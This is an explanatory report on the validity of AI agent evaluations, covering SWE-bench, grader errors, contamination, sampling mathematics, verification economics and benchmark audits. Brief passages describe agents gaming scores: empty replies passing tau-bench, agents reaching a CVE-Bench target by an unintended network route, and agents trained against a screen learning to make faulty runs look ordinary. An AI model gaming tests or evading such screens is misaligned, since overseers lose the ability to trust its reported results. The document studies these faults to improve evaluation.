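# Evaluation Validity and the Judgement of AI Agents as Capability Grows

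## What an agent evaluation measures and why its importance is disputed

An AI agent is a system that works through a task over many steps, such as repairing a program or rebooking a flight, and chooses most of those steps itself. In an agent evaluation, someone gives the agent a task, lets it work, and applies a rule to decide whether it succeeded. Developers consult the results before releasing a new version, buyers use them to choose between products, and researchers use them to track how fast the field is progressing. The methods are still new, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

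As agents have become stronger and cheaper to run, some researchers and engineers have concluded that testing them well now matters more than building them. Others expect success to keep depending mainly on having better models, with testing useful but secondary. Much of the disagreement is about what an evaluation score measures.

### One coding task, from issue text to score

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of programming tasks drawn from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. It is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an environment to work in and a scoring rule, used to compare systems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that had passed screening by professional developers. One task that the developers rated as sound concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. The bug report consists of a title, a few lines of code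 and an error message. The bug is that the function `kernS`, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashes on "(2*x)/(x-1)".

The *model* is the trained AI network itself. It takes in text or other input and produces output, but it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. The *harness* (many authors say "scaffold") is the ordinary software that lets it do these things. It sends the model the bug report, some instructions and a list of tools, carries out the command in the model's reply, and sends back the result. On the SymPy task, the model might first output a command to search the code for `kernS`, then one to run the lines from the report and see the crash, then an edit, and then try again. The harness repeats this loop, records the history, and cuts or summarises it when it grows too long. The agent works in an environment, in this case a copy of SymPy's code from before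 the repair. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, with the record of its steps.

When the run ends, a *grader* determines whether the files the agent changed amount to success. A grader can be a person, another model or a program. SWE-bench uses two sets of automatic tests from the projects' own history. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass with the human developers' fix. For the SymPy task, they include a line asserting that `kernS`, applied to the text in the report, returns the expression 2x/(x−1). Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and they catch repairs that break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

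The agent never receives these tests. A fully *held-out test* is also hidden from the people improving the agent. SWE-bench Verified does not meet that standard because anyone can download it.

An *agent*, then, is a model and a harness working together to complete a task over many steps, and the score belongs to the pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write this as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M. At step t the model's output y is a draw from a distribution that depends on a context c:

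y_t ~ M(· | c_t), where c_t = Context(goal, earlier observations, stored memory).

The function Context is part of the harness, so the model receives only the harness's rendering of the task. Two harnesses can present the same bug report to the same model in ways that lead to different results. OpenAI noted that, on a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early harness built around document retrieval and 28.3% with a later one named CodeR. Neither figure can usefully be called GPT-4's score, although the harness may not account for the whole gap, since these are leaderboard entries rather than results from a controlled experiment.

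### Valid scores and repeatable scores

People usually want to infer something broader from a score than whether an agent can fix SymPy's `kernS`, for instance that it can do software engineering. *Construct validity* is how far a score supports claims about the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits the inference into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric, and a claim. For SWE-bench Verified, the phenomenon is skill at software engineering, the task is repairing a reported bug in an existing Python library, and the metric is the share of tasks whose tests pass. The claim could range from "this agent can repair small Python bugs" to "this agent can do an engineer's job". The score supports the first claim far better,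 because the developers who screened the tasks estimated that fewer than a tenth of the 500 repairs would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, and none of the repairs involves finding out what a customer wants.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered some evidence of construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several forms of such evidence: the test covers the whole ability rather than just the part that is easy to test, its scores correlate with an outside criterion, and they agree with scores on tests of related abilities but not of unrelated ones. For a commercial agent, the most important outside criterion is presumably its performance in real use.

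Inside the benchmark, two stricter conditions apply to each task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, define *task validity* as the condition that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. *Outcome validity* holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent did in fact solve the task. Together they form a chain of equivalences:

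agent has the ability ⇔ agent solves the task ⇔ grader reports success.

Each link can go wrong in either direction. A capable agent may fail because the task is impossible, or an agent without the ability may pass by finding a *shortcut*, a way of earning the score without doing the intended work. Zhu and colleagues give an example from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. Some of its customers ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, and an agent that returns nothing passes these tasks without reading the rules.

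At the grading link, the two errors are a *false reject*, where the grader fails correct work, and a *false accept*, where it passes wrong work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, describes a false reject in which a grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. False accepts are harder to notice, since nobody complains about a pass. The SymPy task looks open to one. Its new test line checks a single expression, so a patch that handled only that exact text would probably pass while leaving the bug in place for similar inputs. The developers who screened the task gave its tests the best possible rating, but the rating scale covered only whether the tests would reject good solutions. The developers could report that a test was too easy to satisfy only in a free-text comment.

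A benchmark can also become less useful over time. *Contamination* occurs when a model is exposed to test tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. *Saturation* occurs when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before that announcement, although faulty tests partly explain the slow progress.

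*Reproducibility*, a different property, is how closely a score recurs when the same team or another one repeats an evaluation. Measurement theorists have long distinguished reliability from validity, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applies the distinction to agents. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results under the same conditions, and has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure.

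A task from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, shows that a score can be reproducible and still wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the task, which is to write table-of-contents entries as text with exact spacing. The example in the agent's instructions starts with one space, but the hidden tests require two. An agent that follows the instructions will therefore score zero every time, whoever runs the test and on whatever machine. To pass, an agent would have to depart from the example or have picked up the expected answer elsewhere, so on this task a contaminated agent could outscore a competent one that follows the instructions.

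The opposite case, in which a sound test gives inconsistent scores, is also common because agents can take different steps each time they run. More runs reduce that uncertainty but don't fix the problem of the missing space.

### The case for measurement

The best-known argument that evaluation has become more important than model-building is Shunyu Yao's April 2025 essay *The Second Half*. Yao, who helped create SWE-bench, divides the history of AI into two halves. In the first, prestige went to new methods. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on its main translation benchmark had about 1,300. That made sense at the time because methods were harder to invent than tasks and applied more widely.

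Yao argues that a general recipe has since changed the balance. Developers train a very large model on text, let it reason before it acts, and improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This recipe now raises scores on almost any benchmark with few new ideas. A researcher's special method might improve one task by 5%, Yao writes, while the next general model improves it by 30% without being designed for it. Harder benchmarks only postpone the same result. Yet in Yao's judgement the economy had hardly changed despite superhuman exam results. Yao attributes this gap to tests that differ from real work in basic ways. Benchmarks usually have an agent work alone from complete instructions, whereas a real customer answers questions along the way. They also treat tasks as independent, although an engineer gets better at a codebase by working in it for months. Yao therefore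 concludes that in the second half "evaluation becomes more important than training".

This is a claim about construct validity. Yao is asking researchers to choose better things to measure, and a benchmark with none of the grading errors described above could still be unrealistic in the way Yao criticizes. The 5% and 30% figures are illustrations rather than measured results.

In February 2026, El Filali and Bedar made a more commercial version of the argument in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. They wrote that evaluations are the "real moat", a business term for an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, because models, prompts and data have become commodities and systematic measurement separates a demonstration from a product. They present this as the consensus among practitioners but cite no survey or count, so it is best read as the opinion of two people who know the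 field. The argument also has a gap, because if every serious company tests its agents well, testing may separate products from demonstrations without giving any company an edge over another. A moat would require tests that rivals cannot reproduce, perhaps because they come from a company's own record of customer failures.

El Filali and Bedar rely here on Anthropic's guide, which does offer a mechanism. Anthropic says that when a stronger model comes out, teams without evaluations face weeks of testing, while teams with them can adjust their prompts and switch in days. This is plausible enough, but Anthropic bases it on what it has seen among its own teams and customers and gives no figures.

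### The case for capability

The opposing view starts from the fact that models tend to get better at many things at once. *Benchmark correlations*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings, and it is still 0.68 when the benchmarks come from different categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension of general capability dominates the scores. If that pattern extends to work that no benchmark covers, a company that switches to the strongest available model gets most of the gain whether or not it can measure the improvement. Yao's own comparison of 5% with 30% supports this view at least as well as it supports the other.

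Stronger models also make testing easier. In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI used AI agents to inspect prompts, tests and failed attempts, and concluded that flaws in evaluations had become easier to detect than they had been even a short time before. On this view, good measurement follows largely from capability, and whoever has the best model will soon have the best tests too.

The case is strong but has gaps. Epoch's correlations are between one benchmark and another, so they cannot rule out a fault that most benchmarks share, such as the solitary, self-contained tasks that Yao describes. High correlations across a wide range of models are also little help to a buyer, who is usually choosing between two or three close rivals. Testers can also fail to notice that a model is better. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests used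 short, one-shot coding problems, which did not show the model's gains on longer work. The by-product argument is weakened by OpenAI's experience with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI already had strong models when it recommended the benchmark in February 2026, but it withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Three meanings of "main differentiator"

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what measurement is supposed to differentiate.

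El Filali and Bedar are talking about products. Two companies may rent the same model but differ in their harnesses, their prompts and how carefully they test changes. Experiments that hold the model fixed bear directly on this version of the claim, as do comparisons of test scores with results in real use. Timing also matters. Anthropic first developed its coding agent, Claude Code, through quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users, and added formal evaluations later. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a developers' blog post of September 2026, goes further and advises teams to begin with instinct and daily use of their own agent, leaving evaluations to a second phase. A successful product can evidently start without evaluations, but it is harder to say whether it can stay ahead without them.

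Measurement and capability are difficult to separate in comparisons between companies that train models. Reinforcement learning needs a grader to decide which attempts to reward, so a developer with better graders may end up with a better model. A developer with more computing power may too. Outsiders see only the resulting model, and they cannot tell from benchmark rankings alone whether better graders or more computing power made it better.

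The claim can also be about kinds of work. Jason Wei's *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* proposes a "verifier's rule" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei was a colleague of Yao's and their arguments are related, but Wei's concerns the tasks rather than the people who test them. A program either passes its tests or does not, while experts may disagree about whether a research report is thorough, so the rule predicts faster progress in programming. Economic models of the cost of checking work reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. If the rule holds, measurability decides which occupations AI changes first, but this could happen without giving any one company an advantage, since every developer can see that code is easy to check. Evidence that coding agents improved faster than report-writing agents would therefore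 support Wei's rule without strengthening or weakening the claim about moats.

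## Theory: how cheaper output and stronger models change the value of a good test

In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question with a reasoning model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, treat this as part of a general trend. For Epoch AI, they tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a given score, and had slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The full report, *The plunging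 price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the 13-fold trend from 2023.

Estimates of this kind vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates that run from about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some performance levels. Louis Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds an index from 21,024 posted prices, finds that prices roughly halved each year at constant capability, a fall of 0.73 log points. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' greater use of tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) outweighed the lower price per token. Zhu's measured price trend also depends heavily on which benchmarks the index includes. Dropping those suspected of contamination moved the trend by 0.49 log points a year, although it left the ranking of models almost unchanged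 (a correlation of 0.998).

These figures measure different things. Developers content with last year's quality can now buy it very cheaply, while those who always move to the newest reasoning model pay about as much per task as before and get better work. Progress therefore gives developers either many cheap outputs or a few good ones, and the value of a good test depends on which they get.

### Picking the best of many outputs

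Suppose a developer has an agent write N solutions to one problem, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Let quality and score both follow a normal curve, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of ρ between them. An output whose score is s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of ρs. The highest of N scores is on average m_N, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, so

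expected gain in quality = ρ × m_N.

The value of m_N is 1.54 for 10 outputs and 3.24 for 1,000. A scoring method that raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore adds 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations with 10 outputs and 0.97 with 1,000. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, a budget that paid for 10 outputs then pays for 130, and the same improvement in scoring adds 0.78 standard deviations.

Generating more outputs is a poor substitute for a better score, since m_N grows very slowly (roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N). With ρ at 0.5, a developer needs about 90 outputs to match the result of 10 outputs with ρ at 0.8, and more than five million to match the result of 1,000.

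However, a stronger model is a good substitute for a better score. If a new release raises the average output by one standard deviation, it helps the developer as much as the better score does at N = 1,000, and the gain applies across all outputs, without selection. The calculation supports better measurement only where outputs are plentiful and vary in quality. If a model's outputs are all about equally good, the standard deviation is small and choosing among them gains little.

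All this assumes independent outputs, free scoring, and a correlation that is as strong among the very best-looking outputs as among ordinary ones. The last assumption is the most fragile. It fails when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, a grader with ρ = 0.8 might have a bug that gives the top score to 1 output in 500, regardless of quality. With 10 outputs, the bug hardly matters, and the expected gain is 1.21. With 100, the gain is 1.64. With 1,000, there is an 86% chance that at least one output triggers the bug, in which case the developer keeps a solution of average quality, and the expected gain drops to 0.35. If quality is normally distributed and the errors are independent of it and follow a power law, the gain eventually shrinks towards zero as N grows.

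A developer who checks the grader against 200 outputs in advance has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no example of such a bug, and in that case will report a good correlation. The effect of the bug sometimes appears in experiments that optimise agents against a score, where the score rises but held-out results do not.

### Drawing until a grader accepts

Many graders, such as software tests, only accept or reject, so a developer can keep generating solutions until one passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested this method, called repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, and found that for many problems correct solutions appeared, but only rarely. If 2% of an agent's outputs are correct, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one correct solution, but the difficulty is recognising it.

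Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, α the false-accept rate and β the false-reject rate. On each attempt, the grader passes a correct output with probability p(1−β) and a wrong one with probability (1−p)α. The developer stops at the first pass, so the chance that the accepted output is correct is

p(1−β) / [p(1−β) + (1−p)α].

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts raise the chance that something passes, but not the chance that what passes is right. The table compares a grader that passes 10% of wrong work with one that passes 1%, with β at 20% for both.

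| Outputs that are correct (p) | Accepted work that is correct, α = 10% | Accepted work that is correct, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 62% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% |
| 80% | 97% | 99.7% |

The better grader adds 48 percentage points with the weakest agent but only about 3 with the strongest. False rejects matter much less. Eliminating them would raise the 14% only to 17%, because a developer who loses a correct solution can try again. The false-accept rate is therefore decisive when weak models produce a lot of cheap output, but a stronger model can make it nearly irrelevant.

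Whether a better grader matters for the strongest agent depends on how much harm mistakes do. The better grader cuts the share of wrong work among that agent's accepted outputs from 3% to 0.3%, and a bank or hospital may care more about that tenfold cut than about the three-point difference. The grader also cuts this share by a larger proportion at p = 80% than at p = 2%.

The leading published study of this problem is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). It used two benchmarks of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a small original set of tests and a much larger extended set. The researchers collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from models of different strength. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then counted how many of those failed the extended tests. Weaker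 models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. For several of these models, accepted solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of repeated sampling could have raised their accuracy to that level.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well and write fragile code that happens to satisfy the tests. This may be true, but the formula gives the same pattern without this assumption. Even if every model's wrong answers were equally likely to pass the tests, a model with a lower p would have a larger share of wrong answers among those accepted.

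Their results also qualify the claim that the number of attempts makes no difference. It holds for a single task, but a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. Their appendix gives values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Its solutions are correct 87% of the time on 58% of tasks, and 13% of the time on the rest. The grader passes every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the formula implies that work accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, on the second 58%, and on the third 42%. Allowing unlimited attempts instead of one raises the share of tasks with a correct accepted answer from 56% to 72%, and the share with a wrong accepted answer from 11% to 28%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if computing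 is free.

The experiments support this. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The models are old and the exercises are tiny compared with the work agents now do, so the exact numbers should not transfer, but the limit on useful attempts should, because it follows from any false-accept rate above zero. Proof checkers never accept an invalid proof, so this limit does not apply to them, and a mathematician can let a weak system make any number of attempts.

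### Broken tasks and strong agents

Stroebl and colleagues also found a different fault while preparing their data. On 28 MBPP tasks, every solution that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was comparison code that raised an error on very large numbers. They removed these tasks, which would otherwise have counted as model failures.

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken in this way and always fail, and that an agent solves a share a of the sound ones. The broken tasks then account for

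0.05 / [0.05 + 0.95(1−a)]

of all its failures. For an agent that solves half the sound tasks, this comes to about 10%. An engineer reading through the failures would learn mostly about the agent. At a = 95% it is 51%, and at 99% it is 84%. The benchmark has not changed, but most of what it now reports as failure is its own faults. Audits of real benchmarks have found higher rates than 5%.

Faults of this type do little harm to rankings. Every agent fails the same faulty tasks, so the order stays the same and each gap between agents shrinks by only a twentieth. A buyer can still tell which of two agents is better. But the faults mislead people who read the score as an absolute level or use the failures to decide what to fix next.

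Rankings can be wrong when some agents can pass the broken tasks. If 5% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solves 90% of the sound tasks and saw the expected answers to the broken ones in training scores 90.5%. It ranks above an agent that solves 95% of the sound tasks but fails the broken ones, which scores 90.25%. The five unearned points are the same at every level of ability, but they matter more among strong agents, whose true differences tend to be small.

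Stronger models thus have two opposing effects on the value of a good test. They make a grader's false accepts less common in accepted work, but they also make faulty tasks a larger share of the benchmark's remaining headroom.

### Telling close rivals apart

A small true difference is also hard to see through chance. Suppose two agents each attempt their own sample of n independent tasks, and a tester wants the conventional standard of evidence: a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the required number of tasks for each agent is about

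n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)².

It takes about 90 tasks to distinguish an agent with a 50% success rate from one with a 70% rate, but about 6,000 to distinguish 80% from 82%. With 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the 80% agent would outscore the 82% agent roughly one time in five. The difference is still worth knowing, since going from 80% to 82% removes a tenth of all failures.

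The number of tasks needed to confirm an improvement rises as agents get better. Suppose each new version fails half as often as the last, so that success goes from 60% to 80%, then to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. Confirming these four improvements takes about 80, 200, 430 and 900 tasks respectively. The usual remedy is to write harder tasks, which bring scores back down to the middle of the range, where the differences between versions are wide. Someone then has to keep writing harder tasks as agents improve.

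A paired design, in which both agents attempt the same tasks, needs fewer tasks than an unpaired one. Only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails help show which is better. If 6% of the tasks are solved only by the better agent and 4% only by the worse one, about 2,000 tasks are enough to establish the two-point difference. If the figures are 3% and 1%, fewer than 800 are enough. Pairing reduces the number of tasks most when the agents are two versions of the same agent, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

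Cheaper output reduces part of this expense. At the prices that Roodman and Bye report for GPQA Diamond, the cost of running 6,000 questions would have fallen from $1,800 in January 2025 to $2.40 within 18 months. Agents that work for hours cost far more per task, but their runs also become cheaper at a given level of performance. However, the formula requires independent tasks. Experts still have to write and check thousands of sound tasks that aren't copied from each other or from public code, unless AI can do that work too.

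### An economy short of checking

Whether it can is the central question in Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which extends the problem from one developer's test suite to the whole economy. Their theory compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate is

c_A = i / K,

where i ranks tasks from easy to hard and K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify is

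c_H = w × t / S,

where w is the wage of a human checker, t is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. For a compiler error t is milliseconds; for a venture-capital investment it is years. Firms automate a task when c_A is below the wage, and they can afford to check it when c_H is below a verification budget B. The two conditions divide all work into four zones.

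| | Checking is affordable | Checking is unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are cheaper than people | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| People are cheaper than agents | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. As K grows, the share agents can do cheaply approaches 100%, while the share people can afford to check is limited by human experience, which people acquire largely by doing routine work. In the simplest version of the theory, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the hours people spend on routine work or simulated practice. If agents take over half the routine work and nobody provides practice in its place, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking each task doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop".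 Experts also make their own work easier to automate, because their corrections and reviews become training data.

Firms then have a private reason to deploy agents whose work nobody has checked, because they collect the savings while others bear much of the damage. The authors conclude that, for individual companies, verification becomes a production technology and "increasingly, their most defensible one". This adds a mechanism to the earlier argument about moats: when anyone can buy execution at the price of computing, profit goes to whoever can vouch for the result. But the theory contains no estimate of the zones' sizes.

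The paper acknowledges that the gap is an imperfect guide to danger. If agents can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to check half, the gap is zero. But if only 30% of all tasks are in both halves, another 20% are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where agents can do the tasks cheaply but people can't afford to check them.

The theory's prediction that checking gets more expensive as experience declines assumes a fixed wage. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues instead let expert pay rise faster than experience, to explain why checking at the frontier of a field is so expensive. Their formula then implies that a less experienced checker is cheaper per task. Both effects may be real, and whether the loss of junior work shrinks the zone of safe automation depends on which is stronger.

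### Is checking tied to human time?

The theory depends on verification remaining a human bottleneck while everything else gets cheaper, and part of this is true by definition. The production side of the model classes any check that becomes measurable, such as passing a unit test, as execution, which agents can do. Human verification is whatever checking remains. Advances in automatic testing therefore can't refute this part of the claim, because they only move the boundary between the two. It is more useful to ask how much checking is left to humans, and whether that amount is growing or shrinking.

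In some fields it is already small. Catalini and colleagues make an exception for "easy verification", where checking an answer is far simpler than producing or understanding it, and give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. The success of coding agents suggests that much of programming is at least close to this category, though the false accepts discussed above show that programming does not fully qualify.

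The assumption looks much stronger for work whose results take years to appear, but the reason has little to do with people. The variable t is a waiting time, and an AI system judging a five-year corporate strategy has to wait the same five years for the outcome as a human director. The theory turns this wait into a human cost by multiplying it by a wage, on the reasoning that the checker is liable for the result throughout. Experienced judges can shorten the wait by anticipating the outcome, which the theory treats as a human advantage, but it might not remain one if models learn to forecast outcomes well.

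Their own literature review includes a rival view from the economist Restrepo, who describes an economy in which machines eventually perform every task essential to growth, after which output expands with computing power. On that view, checking would presumably be one more task to automate. The two theories disagree about whether checking differs in kind from the work being checked, and neither can settle the question without evidence.

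### Using AI to check AI

Catalini and colleagues allow for AI checkers. In their extension, the cost of verification is the lower of the human cost and a machine cost that falls as computing power grows. On its own, this would undo their main result, because with enough computing power the machine cost of every task drops below the budget B and the measurability gap closes.

They object that it only appears to close. If the agent and the checker learned from similar data, they are likely to share blind spots, so the checker passes the mistakes the agent tends to make. Measured verification rises, and confidence rises with it, while the work drifts further from what people wanted. They call this "false confidence".

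The mechanism is sound, and its strength depends on how far the errors overlap. Suppose the grader from before, with α = 10% and β = 20%, checks an agent whose outputs are correct 20% of the time. With this one check, 67% of accepted work is correct. If a second checker has the same error rates and work must pass both, 94% of accepted work is correct when the two make their mistakes independently. This falls to 77% if their verdicts correlate at 0.5, on right and on wrong work alike, and to 67% if they always agree. A checker that shares all the agent's blind spots adds nothing, but in this calculation it does no harm either. Harm arises only if people treat the two approvals as independent and so reduce their own checking or deploy more agents. That seems likely enough in a busy company, but it is a management problem that the company can guard against.

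The theory represents all of this with a single number, a correlation penalty κ that the authors assume to be much greater than 1. Alignment, meaning how closely agents' work matches human intent on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at

T / (T + ηG),

where T is the human time spent on oversight, G is the measurability gap when it is positive, and η is the rate at which unchecked work drifts. Relying on AI checkers multiplies η by κ. With T = 0.5, G = 0.4 and η = 1, alignment settles at 0.56. Setting κ to 10 with the same gap brings it down to 0.11. If the AI checkers also shrink the true gap tenfold, to 0.04, alignment is back at 0.56. They make things worse only if κ exceeds the factor by which they really narrow the gap.

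Catalini and colleagues estimate neither quantity, so they warn of what could go wrong but give no reason to expect the loss to exceed the gain. Stroebl and colleagues left a related question open, since all their graders were tests written by people. AI-assisted audits have found real faults in benchmarks, which is some evidence that the overlap between the errors AI checkers miss and those human reviewers miss is far from complete. A developer could measure this overlap directly by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the AI checker misses, how many a human reviewer misses, and how many both miss.

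### Stretching scarce attention

Even if human checking stays scarce, a cheap and unreliable screen can direct it to where it is most useful. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how far this can go. Someone has K items to look over quickly and time to examine only B of them properly. A fraction p of the items are worth examining. In agent evaluation, these might be the records of runs in which a grader made a mistake, with an AI system flagging suspicious ones for an engineer to read. If J measures, in bits, how much the quick look reveals about whether an item is worth examining, then the share of careful checks that find something is at most about

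p + 0.59 × √(J × K / B).

Suppose 1% of 1,000 run records contain a grading mistake and the engineer can read 10. If the engineer chooses them at random, the expected number of mistakes found is 0.1. A very weak screen, with J = 0.001, raises the limit on the hit rate from 1% to about 20%, or two mistakes in the ten records. With 10,000 records to screen, the limit is about 60%. Cheap screening can therefore multiply what people achieve in a fixed amount of checking time, which weakens the conclusion that this time puts a hard cap on useful output. The returns diminish because the limit on the benefit grows with the square root of the number of items screened, so screening 13 times as many items multiplies the benefit by at most 3.6.

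Reaching the limit is harder than the example suggests. When B is tiny compared with K, large gains require a heavy-tailed distribution of screening scores, so that a few items stand out clearly. If the scores are normally distributed, the benefit grows only logarithmically. Heavy tails help in Lei You's analysis because extreme scores there accurately indicate that an item deserves attention. They were a danger in best-of-N selection because the bug in the earlier example produced extreme scores that had nothing to do with quality.

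The analysis also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the screen. If developers train an agent with the screen's result as part of its reward, the agent may learn to produce faulty runs that look ordinary. J then falls towards zero, and the engineer's hit rate falls back towards p, the rate for records picked at random.

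## Audits of tasks and graders

In an audit, reviewers, who may be people, AI systems or both, regrade work that a grader has already scored. They read the instructions the agent received, the tests that decided its score and, usually, a reference solution by a human expert. Many also read the agents' submissions. They then decide whether the grader's verdict was right and, if not, whether the instructions, the tests or the environment caused the error.

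An audit's findings depend on which runs the auditors read. Failed runs can reveal false rejects but not false accepts, which occur only among passing runs. Two audits of the same benchmark can therefore report very different error rates without contradicting each other.

### An agent that does nothing

In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of questions for people who build or use benchmarks. The questions include whether the agent can get at the answers, and whether a grader that searches a reply for the right phrase would also pass a reply that lists every possible answer. The researchers drew on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won conference awards, and assessed ten of them in detail. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and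 all ten in how their developers reported results.

An agent that returns an empty reply to every customer scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The rules forbid the customer's request in 38% of the tasks, and for those tasks the grader checks only that the agent has changed nothing.

Other errors raised some scores and lowered others. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its random test inputs varied in their values but never in their shape or memory layout. OSWorld, a test of computer use, understated performance. Thirteen of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser had stopped working because websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which lowered the leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.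 WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing, had a smaller error of at most 5.2%. Zhu and colleagues picked the ten benchmarks for their popularity and range, so seven in ten is not an estimate of the rate among benchmarks in general.

They also repaired CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known security holes. One kind of attack makes a database pause with a SLEEP command and infers its contents from the delay. The grader had checked only whether a SLEEP command appeared in the database log, not whether it ran, and this inflated success by 32.5 points. Agents passed on another attack so consistently that the researchers became suspicious and found that agents could reach the target server directly from the same internal network. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. Both faults inflated success rates, so reviewers who looked only at failures would have missed them.

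### What OpenAI found in the tasks that models fail

An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified, even though three developers had screened every task. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they found. They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be so flawed that even the best agent or engineer would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 26 they checked for features that the instructions never mentioned. The other seven had assorted faults.

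A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a test can be too strict. A user had complained that pylint's diagram generator ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds. The human developers fixed this and put part of the logic in a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests load that function by name, although nothing in the bug report hints at the name. If an agent gives its helper a different name or doesn't write one, the tests crash before they check any diagrams, even if its code would draw them all correctly.

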